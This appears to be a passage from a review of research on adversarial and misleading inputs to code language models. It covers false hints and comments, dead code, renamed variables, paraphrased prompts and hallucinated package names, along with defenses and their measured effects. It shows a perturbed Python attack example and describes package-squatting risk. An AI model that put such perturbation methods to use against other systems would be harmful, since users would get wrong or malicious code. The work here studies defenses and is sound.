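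### Working through the problem first

In chain-of-thought prompting, the developer asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Lam and colleagues compared this with direct answers for 17 models on output prediction. These are the average losses, as a share of each model's clean score:

| Perturbation | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming, rewritten conditions and junk code together | 24.6 | 14.6 |
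| Misleading comments | 24.1 | 14.9 |
| Misleading print statements | 23.6 | 19.6 |
| Plausible false hints | 19.7 | 6.2 |

Clean accuracy also rose a lot, from 68.8% to 91.8% for GPT-4o. The direct-answer prompts had two demonstrations and the step-by-step prompts had one, but that difference is unlikely to explain gains this large.

Stronger models benefited most. GPT-4o's average loss fell from 18.1% to 4.2%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 30.9% to 7.0%. Qwen2.5-14B improved only from 30.4% to 27.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash got slightly worse. Print statements were the main problem for both weaker models. A model that traces the program line by line reaches each print statement and may include its false message in its reasoning.

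With step-by-step reasoning, the instruction to ignore comments also became more useful, raising DeepSeek-V3's accuracy under misleading comments from 70.2% to 82.1%. Its accuracy on clean inputs was 92.1%. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B gained less than two percentage points, but the comments had lowered their accuracy less.

Reasoning helped less when Lam and colleagues reversed the task and asked for an input that would produce a given output. With reasoning, the average loss from false hints fell from 20.0% to 11.6%, but Llama 3.1 8B's loss rose from 7.2% to 24.9%. There is no fixed sequence of steps for running a program backwards, so the model has more opportunities to make mistakes.

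### When reasoning makes a false hint worse

o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did surprisingly badly against false hints on output prediction, given that prompted reasoning worked well against them. On the 479 questions that Lam and colleagues took from real coding problems, false hints lowered its score by 19.6 points at its low reasoning setting and by 28.4 points at its high setting, which used over ten times as many tokens.

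More reasoning did cut o3-mini's loss on the same questions from 12.3 to 5.6 points when the comments were ordinary misleading ones, which are often obviously wrong. But a model that trusts a plausible hint can use the extra reasoning to look for a way to make the code agree with it.

A different problem was that QwQ-32B produced redundant tokens. In the worst cases, four of the 479 questions, it wrote more than 32,000 tokens each. In the failures that Lam and colleagues examined, the model first produced the correct output, then identified the conflict with the hint, ran through the code again and again, and finally repeated "Hmm" thousands of times. Its accuracy fell by only about one point overall, so for most users the problem is the cost of the extra tokens, which a limit on answer length would contain.

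Newer reasoning models handle false hints better. In *TREAT*, false hints lowered GPT-5's performance by 0.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.9%, compared with 6.8% for o4-mini and 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. o3-mini was tested on different programs, so its results aren't directly comparable with these.

Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the remaining cases. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad (2025) inserted right and wrong hints into mathematics and logic problems for GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash. Wrong hints hurt performance most on tasks that were already hard for the models. The models often referred to a hint in their reasoning when it was an equation, but often adopted a bare answer without mentioning it. A code comment that states a return value is also a bare answer, though the result may not carry over to code unchanged.

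### Program writing and security checks

A model that writes a program from a perturbed description has no reliable code to trace. Liu and colleagues tested open models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters in this setting, comparing prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. They altered the descriptions in seven ways, including random capital letters and translation into another language and back.

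Reasoning did not consistently make the models more robust. The two kinds of prompt failed on different perturbations, and reasoning was more robust to structural changes to the text than to low-level noise such as typos. Liu and colleagues found that a perturbation could lengthen the chain of reasoning steps, divert it to another branch or oversimplify it.

In one example, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had to write a program that decides the order in which to run a list of tasks, each with a start time and a duration. Given the original text, it planned to sort the tasks by duration. When some letters changed case, it planned to simulate a clock instead, which was arguably a better plan. Neither program looks correct as printed. The first ignores the start times, and the second never removes a finished task from the list, so it would run forever.

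Reasoning does not guarantee robustness in security work either. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, asked six language models whether C and C++ functions contained a vulnerability, then altered the functions without changing what they did. Renaming and fake sanitization, in which code only appears to make its input safe, misled every model. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, was the most robust, with an average relative change in accuracy of 4.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, was the least robust, at 19.1%.

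These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-4o's figure also overstates its robustness, because its accuracy on C++ rose under attack. Wu and colleagues attribute that rise largely to a low score, before the attack, on the functions used for one of the attacks. All six models were weak at the task even without an attack. Their F1 scores, which reflect both missed flaws and false alarms, were 0.61 to 0.66, where guessing would give about 0.5. Asking a model to think longer is unlikely to help if it can barely tell safe code from unsafe code, because it has little to reason from.

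## Cleaning the input before the model answers

A developer can try to remove misleading content before the model answers, either by asking a language model to do it or by running the input through ordinary software such as a code formatter. A warning, by contrast, leaves the content in the prompt and relies on the model to ignore it. How well removal works depends mostly on the perturbation. For example, a branch that never runs is easy to find and delete, but a reworded question contains no trace of its original wording.

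### Asking the model to undo the changes

Zhang and colleagues tried this on function naming and called it "inverse transformation". In the prompt, they list changes an attacker is likely to have made and instruct the model to reverse them before doing its task. Their handwritten instruction begins "Remove the if false statement and the print statement". That covers only some of the changes their attack can make, which also include renaming variables, parameters and object fields, and replacing true/false values.

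Their example is the function that sets up a Python object for sending notifications. The attack added a print statement and several branches under a false condition. Here is roughly what the result looks like, shortened, with some names simplified and the indentation restored. The comments mark the added lines and are not part of the attack:

```python
self.name = application_name
self.notifications = list(notifications)
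if default_notifications:
    if False:                # added
        traverse = 1         # added
    self.defaults = list(default_notifications)
else:
    self.defaults = self.notifications
print("pspace")              # added
self.password = password
self.hostname = hostname
```

At first, Zhang and colleagues used two calls, one in which the model returned the cleaned code and another in which it named that code. GPT-4 removed everything the attack had added to this function. GPT-3.5 deleted the false conditions but left `traverse = 1`, so a line that could never run now runs. This is harmless here because nothing uses `traverse`, but if the dead branch had contained a `return`, the cleaned function would have behaved differently from the original.

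For functions that the model could name before the attack, they describe three outcomes. The model may restore the code and name it correctly, restore it but name it wrongly, or fail at both. They don't report how often each happened, and they leave out a fourth outcome, in which some additions remain but the name is still right. A developer who has the original functions can count all four to see whether the cleaning prompt or the naming prompt needs more work.

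Cleaned code can also differ from the original in ways unrelated to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 print cleaned versions of the same example, both models restored the indentation without being asked. They sometimes wrapped the function in an invented class, and in three of four cases they filled in the function's name. That name is the answer to the task, so a second call could copy the first call's prediction. GPT-3.5 also failed to keep the correct default values, such as `localhost` for the host. Wrong defaults hardly matter for naming a function, but they would matter a lot for translating it or finding bugs in it.

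A later version merges the two steps into one prompt to save queries. The model has to restore the code but reply with only the function's name, so the developer gets no cleaned code to inspect or test. Merging the steps also makes the method very similar to a warning, because the misleading lines are still in the prompt when the model answers.

### A small gain from the handwritten instruction

Zhang and colleagues report overall results only for the single-call version. The table converts some of their percentages into numbers of functions. Each model had correctly named the clean versions of all its functions before the instruction was added.

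| Model | ASR without (%) | ASR with (%) | Attacked functions misnamed | Clean functions misnamed with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.49 | 24.71 | 179 → 150 of 607 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 21.04 | 16.57 | 141 → 111 of 670 | 55 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 25.11 | 19.20 | 119 → 91 of 474 | 96 |
| Claude 2 | 22.99 | 20.97 | 137 → 125 of 596 | 105 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 53.33 | 74.44 | 48 → 67 of 90 | 45 |

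The instruction helped four of the five models a little. For every model except GPT-3.5, perturbed demonstrations worked better.

The last column is a bigger concern. With the instruction, Claude 2 made 12 fewer mistakes on attacked functions but misnamed 105 clean ones. Some of those errors would appear in any second run, because the models' answers vary even at a temperature of 0. Still, with perturbed demonstrations as the defense, Claude 2 misnamed only 80. An instruction to remove things may lead a model to ignore lines it needs.

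Adding an "I don't know" option didn't help. Claude 2's ASR rose to 23.5%, slightly higher than with no defense. GPT-3.5's fell to 6.6%, but only because it declined to name 74% of the attacked functions.

### Letting GPT-4 write the instruction

Zhang and colleagues got much better results when they had GPT-4 write the cleaning instruction, a method they call meta-prompting. They did this in two ways.

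In the example-based version, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 a couple of functions before and after the attack, without explaining what had changed. GPT-4 wrote an instruction to return the code to its clean form by removing "any extraneous and unnecessary lines or elements". In the perturbation-aware version, they also told GPT-4 which kinds of change to expect. It then wrote a more specific instruction to remove print statements and dead code, correct replaced values, and restore the original names of variables, parameters and fields. Both instructions also required the restored code to be syntactically correct and keep its original logic.

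GPT-4 writes the instruction only once, so the method adds almost nothing to the cost of each query. The table shows the percentage of functions that each model misnamed. The clean figures are 100 minus the published accuracy.

| Cleaning instruction | GPT-3.5, attacked (ASR) | GPT-3.5, clean | GPT-4, attacked (ASR) | GPT-4, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.49 | 0 by definition | 21.04 | 0 by definition |
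| Handwritten | 24.71 | 7.41 | 16.57 | 8.21 |
| Example-based | 10.48 | 10.29 | 4.30 | 4.60 |
| Perturbation-aware | 6.07 | 5.70 | 3.86 | 5.04 |

With the perturbation-aware instruction, the attack success rate fell by about four-fifths for both models. This is the largest improvement Zhang and colleagues report for any defense that doesn't let the model decline to answer.

They write that the attack had no effect when the model was given the example-based instruction, because every function it had named correctly in clean form kept its correct name after the attack. Their table contradicts this, since GPT-3.5 still misnamed 10.48% of the attacked functions and GPT-4 misnamed 4.3%.

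The table does support the weaker claim that, with either of GPT-4's instructions, attacked functions were no harder overall than clean ones. The models misnamed both about equally often, although they may have failed on different functions in the two tests. With the handwritten instruction, they still misnamed attacked functions two to three times as often as clean ones.

The comparison between instructions is flawed because the results seem to come from different sets of functions. GPT-3.5's four percentages for the GPT-4-written instructions correspond to whole numbers of functions out of 544, but not out of 607. GPT-4's four percentages fit a total of 674 better than 670. Zhang and colleagues may have rerun the models on the clean functions before this test.

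The difference is trivial for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, the smaller set might have left out functions that were easy to attack. Suppose that all 63 missing functions were ones that GPT-3.5 misnamed despite the handwritten instruction. Its ASR with that instruction would then have been

$$\frac{150 - 63}{544} = 16.0\%$$

on the smaller set. This is still well above 10.48% and 6.07%, so the change in the set is unlikely to explain the improvement.

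The reason GPT-4's wording worked better is less clear. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is almost the same as theirs, apart from extra requirements such as keeping the original logic. Scope may also matter, because the handwritten instruction mentions one false branch and one print statement, but the attack can change up to five places in a function. Asking for renamed variables to be restored is a less likely explanation, because adding a renaming step to the handwritten instruction made it work less well.

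The instruction may also work without much cleaning. When GPT-3.5 had to output its cleaned version of the notification function under the example-based instruction, it left in a print statement and several pointless assignments. Yet the same instruction cut GPT-3.5's ASR by almost two-thirds on the naming task. Perhaps it only makes the model give less weight to lines that look out of place, which would be enough to name a function but not to translate one.

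These results cover a single instruction of each kind, two models from 2023 and one task. A developer trying meta-prompting should generate several instructions and compare them on a small test set, since another request to GPT-4 could produce a better or worse one. The example-based version is worth trying first because it needs only a few pairs of inputs, which a script can produce.

### Why a paraphrase is harder to undo

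Cleaning does not have to recover the exact original. Write *T* for a perturbation and *C* for the cleaning step. It is enough that *C*(*x*) means the same as *x* and that

$$C(T(x)) = C(x)$$

The cleaning step turns the original and altered inputs into the same text, so the perturbation can't affect the model's answer. Any difference between the answers comes from chance variation between runs.

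A rule can remove simple dead code by deleting every branch whose condition is literally `False`. It can recognise such a branch without understanding the rest of the program, and the deletion almost never changes what the program does. The meaningless ending that Zhuo and colleagues added to database questions would be just as easy to delete for anyone who had seen it before, and deleting it would bring Codex's accuracy on GeoQuery back from 35.7% to 57.1%.

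A rule can't detect a paraphrase. "What information can you provide on Missouri's population?" is a normal English question, and nothing marks it as altered. The original could have been "what is the population of missouri" or a request for the state's population density. To satisfy the equation, the cleaning step would have to turn every phrasing of a question into the same one. That requires working out what the question means, which is a large part of what the code model has to do anyway. If the cleaning step gets the meaning wrong, the code model receives a clear but incorrect question, without the user's original wording.

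Renamed variables fall between these cases. The original names are gone, so a model told to restore them has to guess. But the program still distinguishes one variable from another, and any consistent set of names leaves its behaviour unchanged.

### Repairing written descriptions

In programming problems, too, some alterations are easier to undo than others. *ReCode* (2022) alters problem descriptions with random capital letters, synonyms, and back-translation, which means translating the text into another language, usually German, and then back into English. A developer can correct the capital letters with a simple rule, but translating the text again doesn't reverse a back-translation, because one German sentence can correspond to many English ones.

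Rabbi and colleagues had a language model repair altered docstrings before the code model saw them. The repair helped only marginally with simple perturbations and sometimes made results worse for perturbations that changed the wording. A likely reason for the worse results is that a docstring with a few words replaced by synonyms is still readable, so the repairing model has nothing obvious to fix and may introduce a change of its own.

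The small gain on simple perturbations is more surprising, because these perturbations lowered scores a lot. Under the strict five-out-of-five score, random capital letters cut the number of problems solved by the four oldest models in the study by 71% on average across three programming languages, and back-translation cut it by 51%.

This may be partly because there was less to recover than these figures suggest. The strict score also penalises inconsistency, which no repair to the prompt can fix, and the four old models solved so few of the original problems that their percentages are unstable. When Rabbi and colleagues required only three passes out of five, altered docstrings lowered the scores of the two newer models, Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, by only 6% to 14%.

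A repair step should not "correct" names that the code depends on. *ReCode* faces the same risk when it makes random changes to prompts, because a change to "Create a list a[][]" could damage the variable `a`. It therefore parses the problem together with the reference solution, collects the names of functions, variables and types, and leaves those words alone. A developer can protect the names in the prompt, or table and column names in a database schema, in the same way. But a new problem has no reference solution, so the repair step could still change a name that appears only in the description.

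Other prompts need missing information restored rather than their wording corrected. In the master's thesis *Prompt robustness in code generation*, Yu (2026) tested CodeT5+, an open code model, on 200 MBPP problems altered by adding typos, substituting synonyms or removing essential information. Typos did the most damage, synonyms did very little, and omissions caused a steady decline. Yu then added a lightweight agent that restores omitted context and gives hints about which software libraries to use. Pass@1 rose to 27.0%, from between 25.5% and 26.0%.

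That is a gain of only two or three problems out of 200. When the model had five or ten attempts per problem, it scored slightly higher with the agent than it did on the original prompts without the agent. This suggests the library hints help with ordinary problems too, so the gain may have little to do with repairing omissions. Testing the agent on the original prompts would separate the two effects.

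Leaving out essential information also changes what the prompt means, so omissions aren't perturbations in the sense used for the other tests. An agent can restore a missing requirement only by finding it elsewhere, such as in the surrounding code or a library's documentation. If the requirement isn't written down anywhere, the agent has to ask the user or guess.

### Cleaning with ordinary tools

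Ordinary software can clean code without another call to a language model. It is fast, gives the same result every time and never invents a class name. But each tool also throws away something that the model might have used:

| Tool | Removes | Also discards | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatter | Odd spacing, tabs and line breaks | Almost nothing | Names, comments, dead code |
| Comment removal | Misleading comments | Accurate comments | Docstrings, print statements |
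| Dead-code removal | Branches that can never run, unused variables | Unfinished code that the user wants kept | Print statements, conditions that the tool can't prove false |
| Uniform variable names | Misleading names | The information in good names | Comments, dead code |

A formatter does the least harm, but it may have little to recover. Rabbi and colleagues gave models a partly written solution to complete, after changing either its layout or its code. The code changes included dead code, renamed variables, swapped operands and loops rewritten in another form. These are the percentages of problems solved, with three passes out of five required for the altered versions:

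| Model | Language | Unaltered | Layout changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder 7B | Java | 86 | 83 | 62 |
| Magicoder 7B | C++ | 61 | 62 | 53 |
| Magicoder 7B | JavaScript | 74 | 73 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Java | 77 | 81 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | C++ | 63 | 63 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | JavaScript | 68 | 68 | 55 |

Layout changes barely affected these two models, so a formatter could have helped them very little. Changes to the code itself lowered their scores by 8 to 24 points.

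Removing dead code looks more promising. Dead code was by far the most harmful change to the code in the results for individual perturbations, which cover only the four older models. CodeGen 6B solved 55% of the Java problems from the original partial solution, 31% to 37% with renamed variables, and 7% with dead code added. These figures count a problem as solved only with five passes out of five, which exaggerates the damage, but dead code still did much more harm than the other changes. Deleting exactly the added code would restore the original partial solution and undo all of this loss.

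Removing unused code from a prompt is difficult because many tools need a complete program. In a half-written function, a variable may be unused only because the model hasn't yet written the code that uses it. A tool that deletes unused variables would remove the stray `left, right = 0, len(nums) - 1` that Hossen and Hei append to a problem, but it would also remove that line when it is a useful start on a solution. Deleting only branches that can't run is safer, but an attacker can get around a simple version of that rule with a condition such as `len(text) < 0`, which is always false but takes some analysis to recognise.

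Print statements need their own rule. Deleting them all would have removed some of the lines in the attack on function names, but it would also ruin any program whose purpose is to print something.

Removing comments can work much better than telling a model to ignore them. In the output-prediction test by Lam and colleagues, telling DeepSeek-V3 to ignore comments recovered hardly any of the accuracy it had lost when answering directly. The clean programs in that test had no comments, so stripping the comments from the attacked programs should restore the clean programs and all of the lost accuracy.

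Deleting comments is riskier in real code, where they may explain why the code does something odd or describe the task itself. One of the layout changes used by Rabbi and colleagues turns docstrings into ordinary comments, so a tool that deletes comments would then delete the problem statement. Such a tool can also miss false statements in docstrings, because Python treats a docstring as part of the program and a standard parser keeps it.

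Removing comments is therefore best suited to tasks where the code alone determines the answer, such as predicting what a program returns. In a security review, the developer may want to keep the original comments as well, because a comment that contradicts the code can indicate a mistake.

### Giving every variable a plain name

Uniform variable names involve the biggest trade-off. The tool renames variables in the order in which they appear, so that every renamed version of a program comes out the same. Here is the function from the earlier example, which counts how often neighbouring characters in a string differ, after comment removal, dead-code removal and renaming:

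```python
def f1(v1):
    v2 = 0
    for v3, v4 in zip(v1, v1[1:]):
        if v3 != v4:
            v2 += 1
    return v2
```

The tool turns the original function and versions with other variable names, a false comment or a `while False` loop into the same text, so those perturbations can no longer affect the answer. But the cleaned function looks just like the output of a renaming attack, and the tool rewrites every input this way, including clean ones. Models do noticeably worse without descriptive names, so this defense could lose more accuracy than it saves.

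Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common misleading inputs are. Let *S* be the model's accuracy on clean inputs, *P* its accuracy on perturbed ones, and *S′* its accuracy on cleaned inputs, which is the same for both kinds if the cleaning works perfectly. If a share *q* of inputs is perturbed, cleaning raises overall accuracy when

$$S' > (1 - q)S + qP, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{S - S'}{S - P}$$

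Suppose a model gets 80% of clean inputs and 60% of perturbed inputs right without renaming, and 75% of either kind right with it. Renaming then improves overall accuracy only if more than a quarter of inputs are perturbed. Where comments don't matter to the program, accuracy after removing them is about the same as on clean inputs, so even rare attacks would justify removing them.

Wu and colleagues recommend uniform names as a possible remedy, because names could still mislead the 2024 and 2025 models they tested. They don't measure how well this works. Security review is one task where discarding names might be worth the lost information. A function with a reassuring name would become `f1`, so the model would have to rely on the function's code.

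The language models showed a similar weakness in tests of translation between Java and C#. They resisted most structural changes better than older models trained specifically for the task, but their scores fell more when the attack changed function signatures (a function's name and parameters). Part of that drop may come from the scoring method, which compared the wording of the translation with a reference. Two other measures made the language models look more robust, especially against this attack.

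For translation, the tool has to keep a list of the names it replaced and restore them afterwards, or the user will receive a program with variables called `v1` and `v2`. It also must not rename anything that other files refer to, such as an object's fields or a library's functions. An attacker who changes one of those names can break the program, so such changes are easier to catch by running the program than by cleaning the text.

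## Voting over several answers, retrieving facts and running tests

Cleaning produces one new version of the input, and the answer depends on that version being right. A developer can instead make several versions, send each one to the model and take the most common answer. Two other checks use information from outside the model. One looks up facts, such as which software packages exist, and the other runs the program the model has written.

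### Voting on altered copies

Suppose a developer makes five paraphrases of every question, and the model has a 25% chance of getting any one of them wrong. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that wrong answers always agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. The vote fails when at least three of the five answers are wrong:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.25^3 \cdot 0.75^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.25^4 \cdot 0.75 + 0.25^5 \approx 10.4\%$$

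With nine paraphrases, the error rate falls to 4.9%.

Errors on versions of the same question are rarely independent, though. Suppose the model gets every version of one question in five wrong, perhaps because all the paraphrases keep the same ambiguous word. If the overall error rate is still 25%, the model gets 6.25% of the versions of the other questions wrong. A vote of five removes almost all of those errors but none of the shared ones, so it only reduces the error rate to 20.2%. Adding more versions cannot bring it below 20%. Voting can also increase errors on questions the model usually gets wrong. If it gets 60% of the versions of a question wrong, a vote of five will be wrong 68% of the time.

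The copies therefore have to differ in whatever the attacker changed. Renaming variables at random can remove a carefully chosen misleading name, but it leaves a false comment in every copy.

Voting of this kind comes from research on images, where it is called randomized smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) classified many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and proved that the majority answer cannot change if the attacker's alteration is small enough. *CluCERT* (2025) applies the idea to sentences by swapping words for similar ones. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes SmoothLLM, a randomized defense against prompts designed to extract objectionable content from a chatbot. Success at classifying sentences or refusing harmful requests doesn't show how well voting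 would protect a code model.

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, did test it on code. They made 100 copies of each program. In each copy, they randomly picked 90% of the names and inserted, replaced or deleted characters in them, changing every occurrence of a name the same way. The model then classified each copy. The first two rows of the table average over three attacks, and the last two cover one attack.

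| Model | Task | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Clone detection | 96.7 → 96.7 | 21.5 → 1.3 |
| CodeBERT | Defect detection | 61.9 → 62.2 | 42.4 → 9.7 |
| StarCoder | Defect detection | 50.1 → 49.0 | 86.5 → 30.0 |
| CodeLlama | Defect detection | 48.2 → 45.8 | 68.7 → 28.7 |

The most convincing result is for clone detection, which means judging whether two pieces of code do the same thing. CodeBERT, an older and much smaller model, was good at this task and stayed good at it. On defect detection, voting also beat two defenses that need further training, which left CodeBERT's attack success rate at 21.8% and 27.3%.

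The results for StarCoder and CodeLlama are much less informative. Defect detection has only two possible answers, and both models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Even a useless model that always gave the same answer would withstand every attack.

Han and colleagues also calculate how many names an attacker could change without affecting the vote. For defect detection this was 1.63 names on average, in programs with 6.55 names. The reasoning is easiest to follow if the copies blank out names instead of editing them. Suppose a program has ten names, each copy keeps one at random, and the model is right on 95% of such copies. An attacker who changes *r* names affects only the copies that keep one of them, so the share of correct answers is still at least

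$$95\% - \frac{r}{10}$$

which is a majority for up to four changed names. But in the experiments, Han and colleagues edited characters and did not blank the names out. Part of the attacker's name can survive that, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the method they tested. They also don't report any attack aimed at the vote itself.

### Comparing programs by their outputs

Counting votes is easy when the answer is a label. Two correct programs, however, can have entirely different texts. The solution is to run them on the same inputs and compare what they return. Here are four invented attempts at the earlier function that counts how often neighbouring characters differ:

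| Program | `'0011'` | `'0101'` | empty string |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: compares pairs using `zip` | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B: loops over positions | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C: counts distinct characters, minus one | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| D: starts by reading `text[0]` | 1 | 3 | error |

A and B behave identically, so they form the largest group, and the system returns one of them. The first input alone would not have separated any of the programs.

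Requiring identical behaviour on every input is harsh on a program like D, which fails only on the empty string. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, therefore give partial credit. If program *i* returns $o_{i,k}$ on input *k*, its score is

$$S(i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{k} \mathbb{1}[\,o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}\,]$$

which counts every match with every other program. A and B score 6 each, D scores 5 and C scores 3. (Launer and colleagues would discard D for crashing. Other versions treat the error as one more output, as these scores do.)

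The same method works for database queries. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) points out that a system may not need to choose a query, since it can return the result that the candidate queries agree on.

On ordinary prompts, the benefit varies a lot. Launer and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to generate 64 programs for each problem in the LiveCodeBench benchmark. On average, 30.8% of the programs were correct, while the chosen program was correct for 41.2% of problems. They used the benchmark's test inputs without the expected outputs, but most real systems would have to generate their own inputs.

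Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, had three newer Gemini models write 50 programs per problem. They report that comparing outputs beat majority voting by 19 to 52 points, but their version of majority voting throws out any program that crashes on any generated input. Taking the first program with valid syntax did almost as well as comparing outputs. On a stricter version of HumanEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.0% with the first valid program and at most 98.8% with output comparison. But on a stricter MBPP, Gemini 3 Flash at its highest reasoning setting scored higher with the first valid program, at 92.9% compared with at most 91.5%.

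The choice of inputs mattered far more than the voting rule. Using Gemini 3 Flash and only the examples from the problem statement, one version of the method chose a correct program for 86.6% of problems. This rose to 97.2% when a language model listed kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then filled in values for each.

Neither study altered the prompts, so these gains show improved general accuracy, not robustness. Launer and colleagues also found that their models agreed substantially on wrong solutions. A misleading prompt would probably make this worse, because all the programs would come from the same text. Generating ten programs from each of five paraphrases should give more varied errors than generating fifty from one prompt.

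### Looking up package names

Voting can't help much when the model lacks a fact. Code models often recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under one of those names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* tested seven defenses against this on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The tests covered Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust.

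Five of the defenses change only how the model picks each next token. The sixth, Self-Refine, has the model criticise and revise its own answer up to five times. The seventh, retrieval, searches the language's package registry and adds five entries to the prompt.

The harshest test used prompts that told the model to install a package that didn't exist. Without a defense, between 46.6% and 92.5% of the package names that the models gave were invented, depending on the model and language. On ordinary prompts the range was 7.6% to 63.1%. The next table averages the published rates for the harsh test over the eight models:

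| Language | No defense (%) | Retrieval (%) | Self-Refine (%) | Models with a lower rate under retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 73.3 | 37.7 | 53.4 | 8 of 8 |
| JavaScript | 76.2 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 8 of 8 |
| Ruby | 86.3 | 78.3 | 74.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Rust | 57.1 | 63.3 | 54.3 | 2 of 8 |

The best result was for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on Python, where retrieval cut the rate of invented packages from 77.2% to 11.4%. The study cites this as evidence that retrieval can make even a small model highly resistant. But with retrieval, the same model still invented 82.5% of its Ruby packages, and its rate for Rust rose from 49.7% to 55.9%.

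Self-Refine worked best for the largest model, Llama 8B, in all four languages. The defenses that change only token choice were unreliable. According to the study, this is because they add no information about which packages exist, while the invented name in the prompt is a strong cue.

A user can also see more invented names even when the rate falls. With retrieval, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's rate for Python fell from 73.2% to 41.0%, but the number of invented names rose from 423 to 1,156 because the model listed far more packages. The number matters because an attacker needs a user to install only one of them. For Gemma 4B, the number fell from 1,232 to 277.

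A developer can avoid much of this problem by looking up every package name in the registry after the model answers, which is how the study identified invented names. The lookup catches any unregistered name, regardless of the prompt. It can't catch an invented name that an attacker has already registered, so the developer also needs a list of trusted packages or a check of who published each one.

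These results for false instructions don't show that retrieval would help with perturbed inputs.

### Running the program against an independent check

A system can also run tests on each program the model writes. It then keeps a program that passes, or sends the error messages back to the model and asks it to fix the program. The tests can improve the result only if they are correct.

Translated code is easy to test because the original program shows what the new one should do. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, translated 50 files from C to Rust. Their system first compiles the Rust code, then runs both programs on many generated inputs and compares the results. If either check fails, the system returns the error to the model for another attempt.

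Without repairs, GPT-4o mini succeeded in at least one of five runs for 69% of the files. One round of repair raised that to 78%, and three more rounds added only one percentage point. Newer reasoning models also improved most in the first round.

Weiss and colleagues then altered the C code in 51 ways that preserved its behaviour, including typos in comments, meaningless variable names and dead code. On average, this lowered the success rate by about one percentage point without repair and hardly at all with it. They chose changes that might occur in practice and did not search for harmful ones. The changes did so little damage even without repair that the experiment can't show how much repair would help against a real attack.

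When the system could translate several of the altered copies and keep any result that passed the checks, the success rate was up to 9% higher than with the original code alone. This method needs only one correct answer if the checks are reliable, while a majority vote needs most of the answers to be correct.

### When the tests share the mistake

A model that writes a program from a description usually has no original program to compare it with. It can write its own tests, but it will write them from the same description. Suppose a reworded problem leads the model to think that the function should count distinct characters, minus one. It writes program C from the earlier table, along with this test:

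```python
assert count_changes('0101') == 1
```

The wrong program passes, while programs A and B fail. If the system asks for a repair, the model may turn a correct program into a wrong one.

Tests that models write for their own code are unreliable even without an attack. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that on HumanEval and MBPP, a program that failed such tests was more likely to be correct than wrong.

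*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) more directly examines the problem of a misleading source. Models wrote tests after reading a faulty program, and only 2.98% of the tests exposed the fault by failing on that program and passing on the corrected one. The models also wrote many more tests that accepted the faulty behaviour than after reading the corrected program. The misleading text was code, so the figure may differ for a misleading description.

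*ExeCRE* (2026) tries to make self-written tests more reliable. Its system compares the outputs of many programs, estimates which program is most likely to be right, and builds the tests from that one. This should filter out occasional errors, but if most of the programs are based on the same misreading, the system will probably pick one of them as its reference.

It is better to take the tests from a source the misleading text hasn't affected, such as an existing test suite or examples the user wrote. For example, Hossen and Hei's attack leaves the sample calls in HumanEval problems intact, so a system could run them on every program before returning it. But one or two samples will miss many errors, and an attacker who can edit the whole prompt can change the samples too.

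## Small changes to the model from little data

The defenses described so far don't make the model itself harder to mislead, so a developer has to apply them on every call. A team that runs an open model, such as CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder, on its own hardware can instead change the model once.

To edit a model, the team has to read its hidden states (the numbers each layer computes for each token), calculate gradients, and then run the altered copy. Memory is the main obstacle. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Ordinary training also stores gradients and running averages for every weight, bringing the total to roughly 112 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor can hold. Changing only a small part of the model avoids most of this extra memory.

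The number of values a method changes is a poor guide to how much data it needs. CREME uses two versions of one prompt to change about 45 million values in a single layer of CodeLlama 7B. DefensiveTokens, which are trained vectors placed before the prompt, contain about 20,000 values but require 51,000 training examples.

### Editing one layer from one pair of prompts

*Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CREME. In one of the paper's examples, a HumanEval problem asks for 2 to the power of *n*, modulo *p*, and CodeLlama solved it with `pow(2, n, p)`. When typos changed "modulo" to "mmodulo" and "numerics" to "numerixs", the model wrote `(n * 2) % p`, which is wrong.

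CREME first looks for the layer where a repair would do the most good:

1. The model attempts the problem several times from the original prompt and from the perturbed one, and unit tests give the two pass rates.
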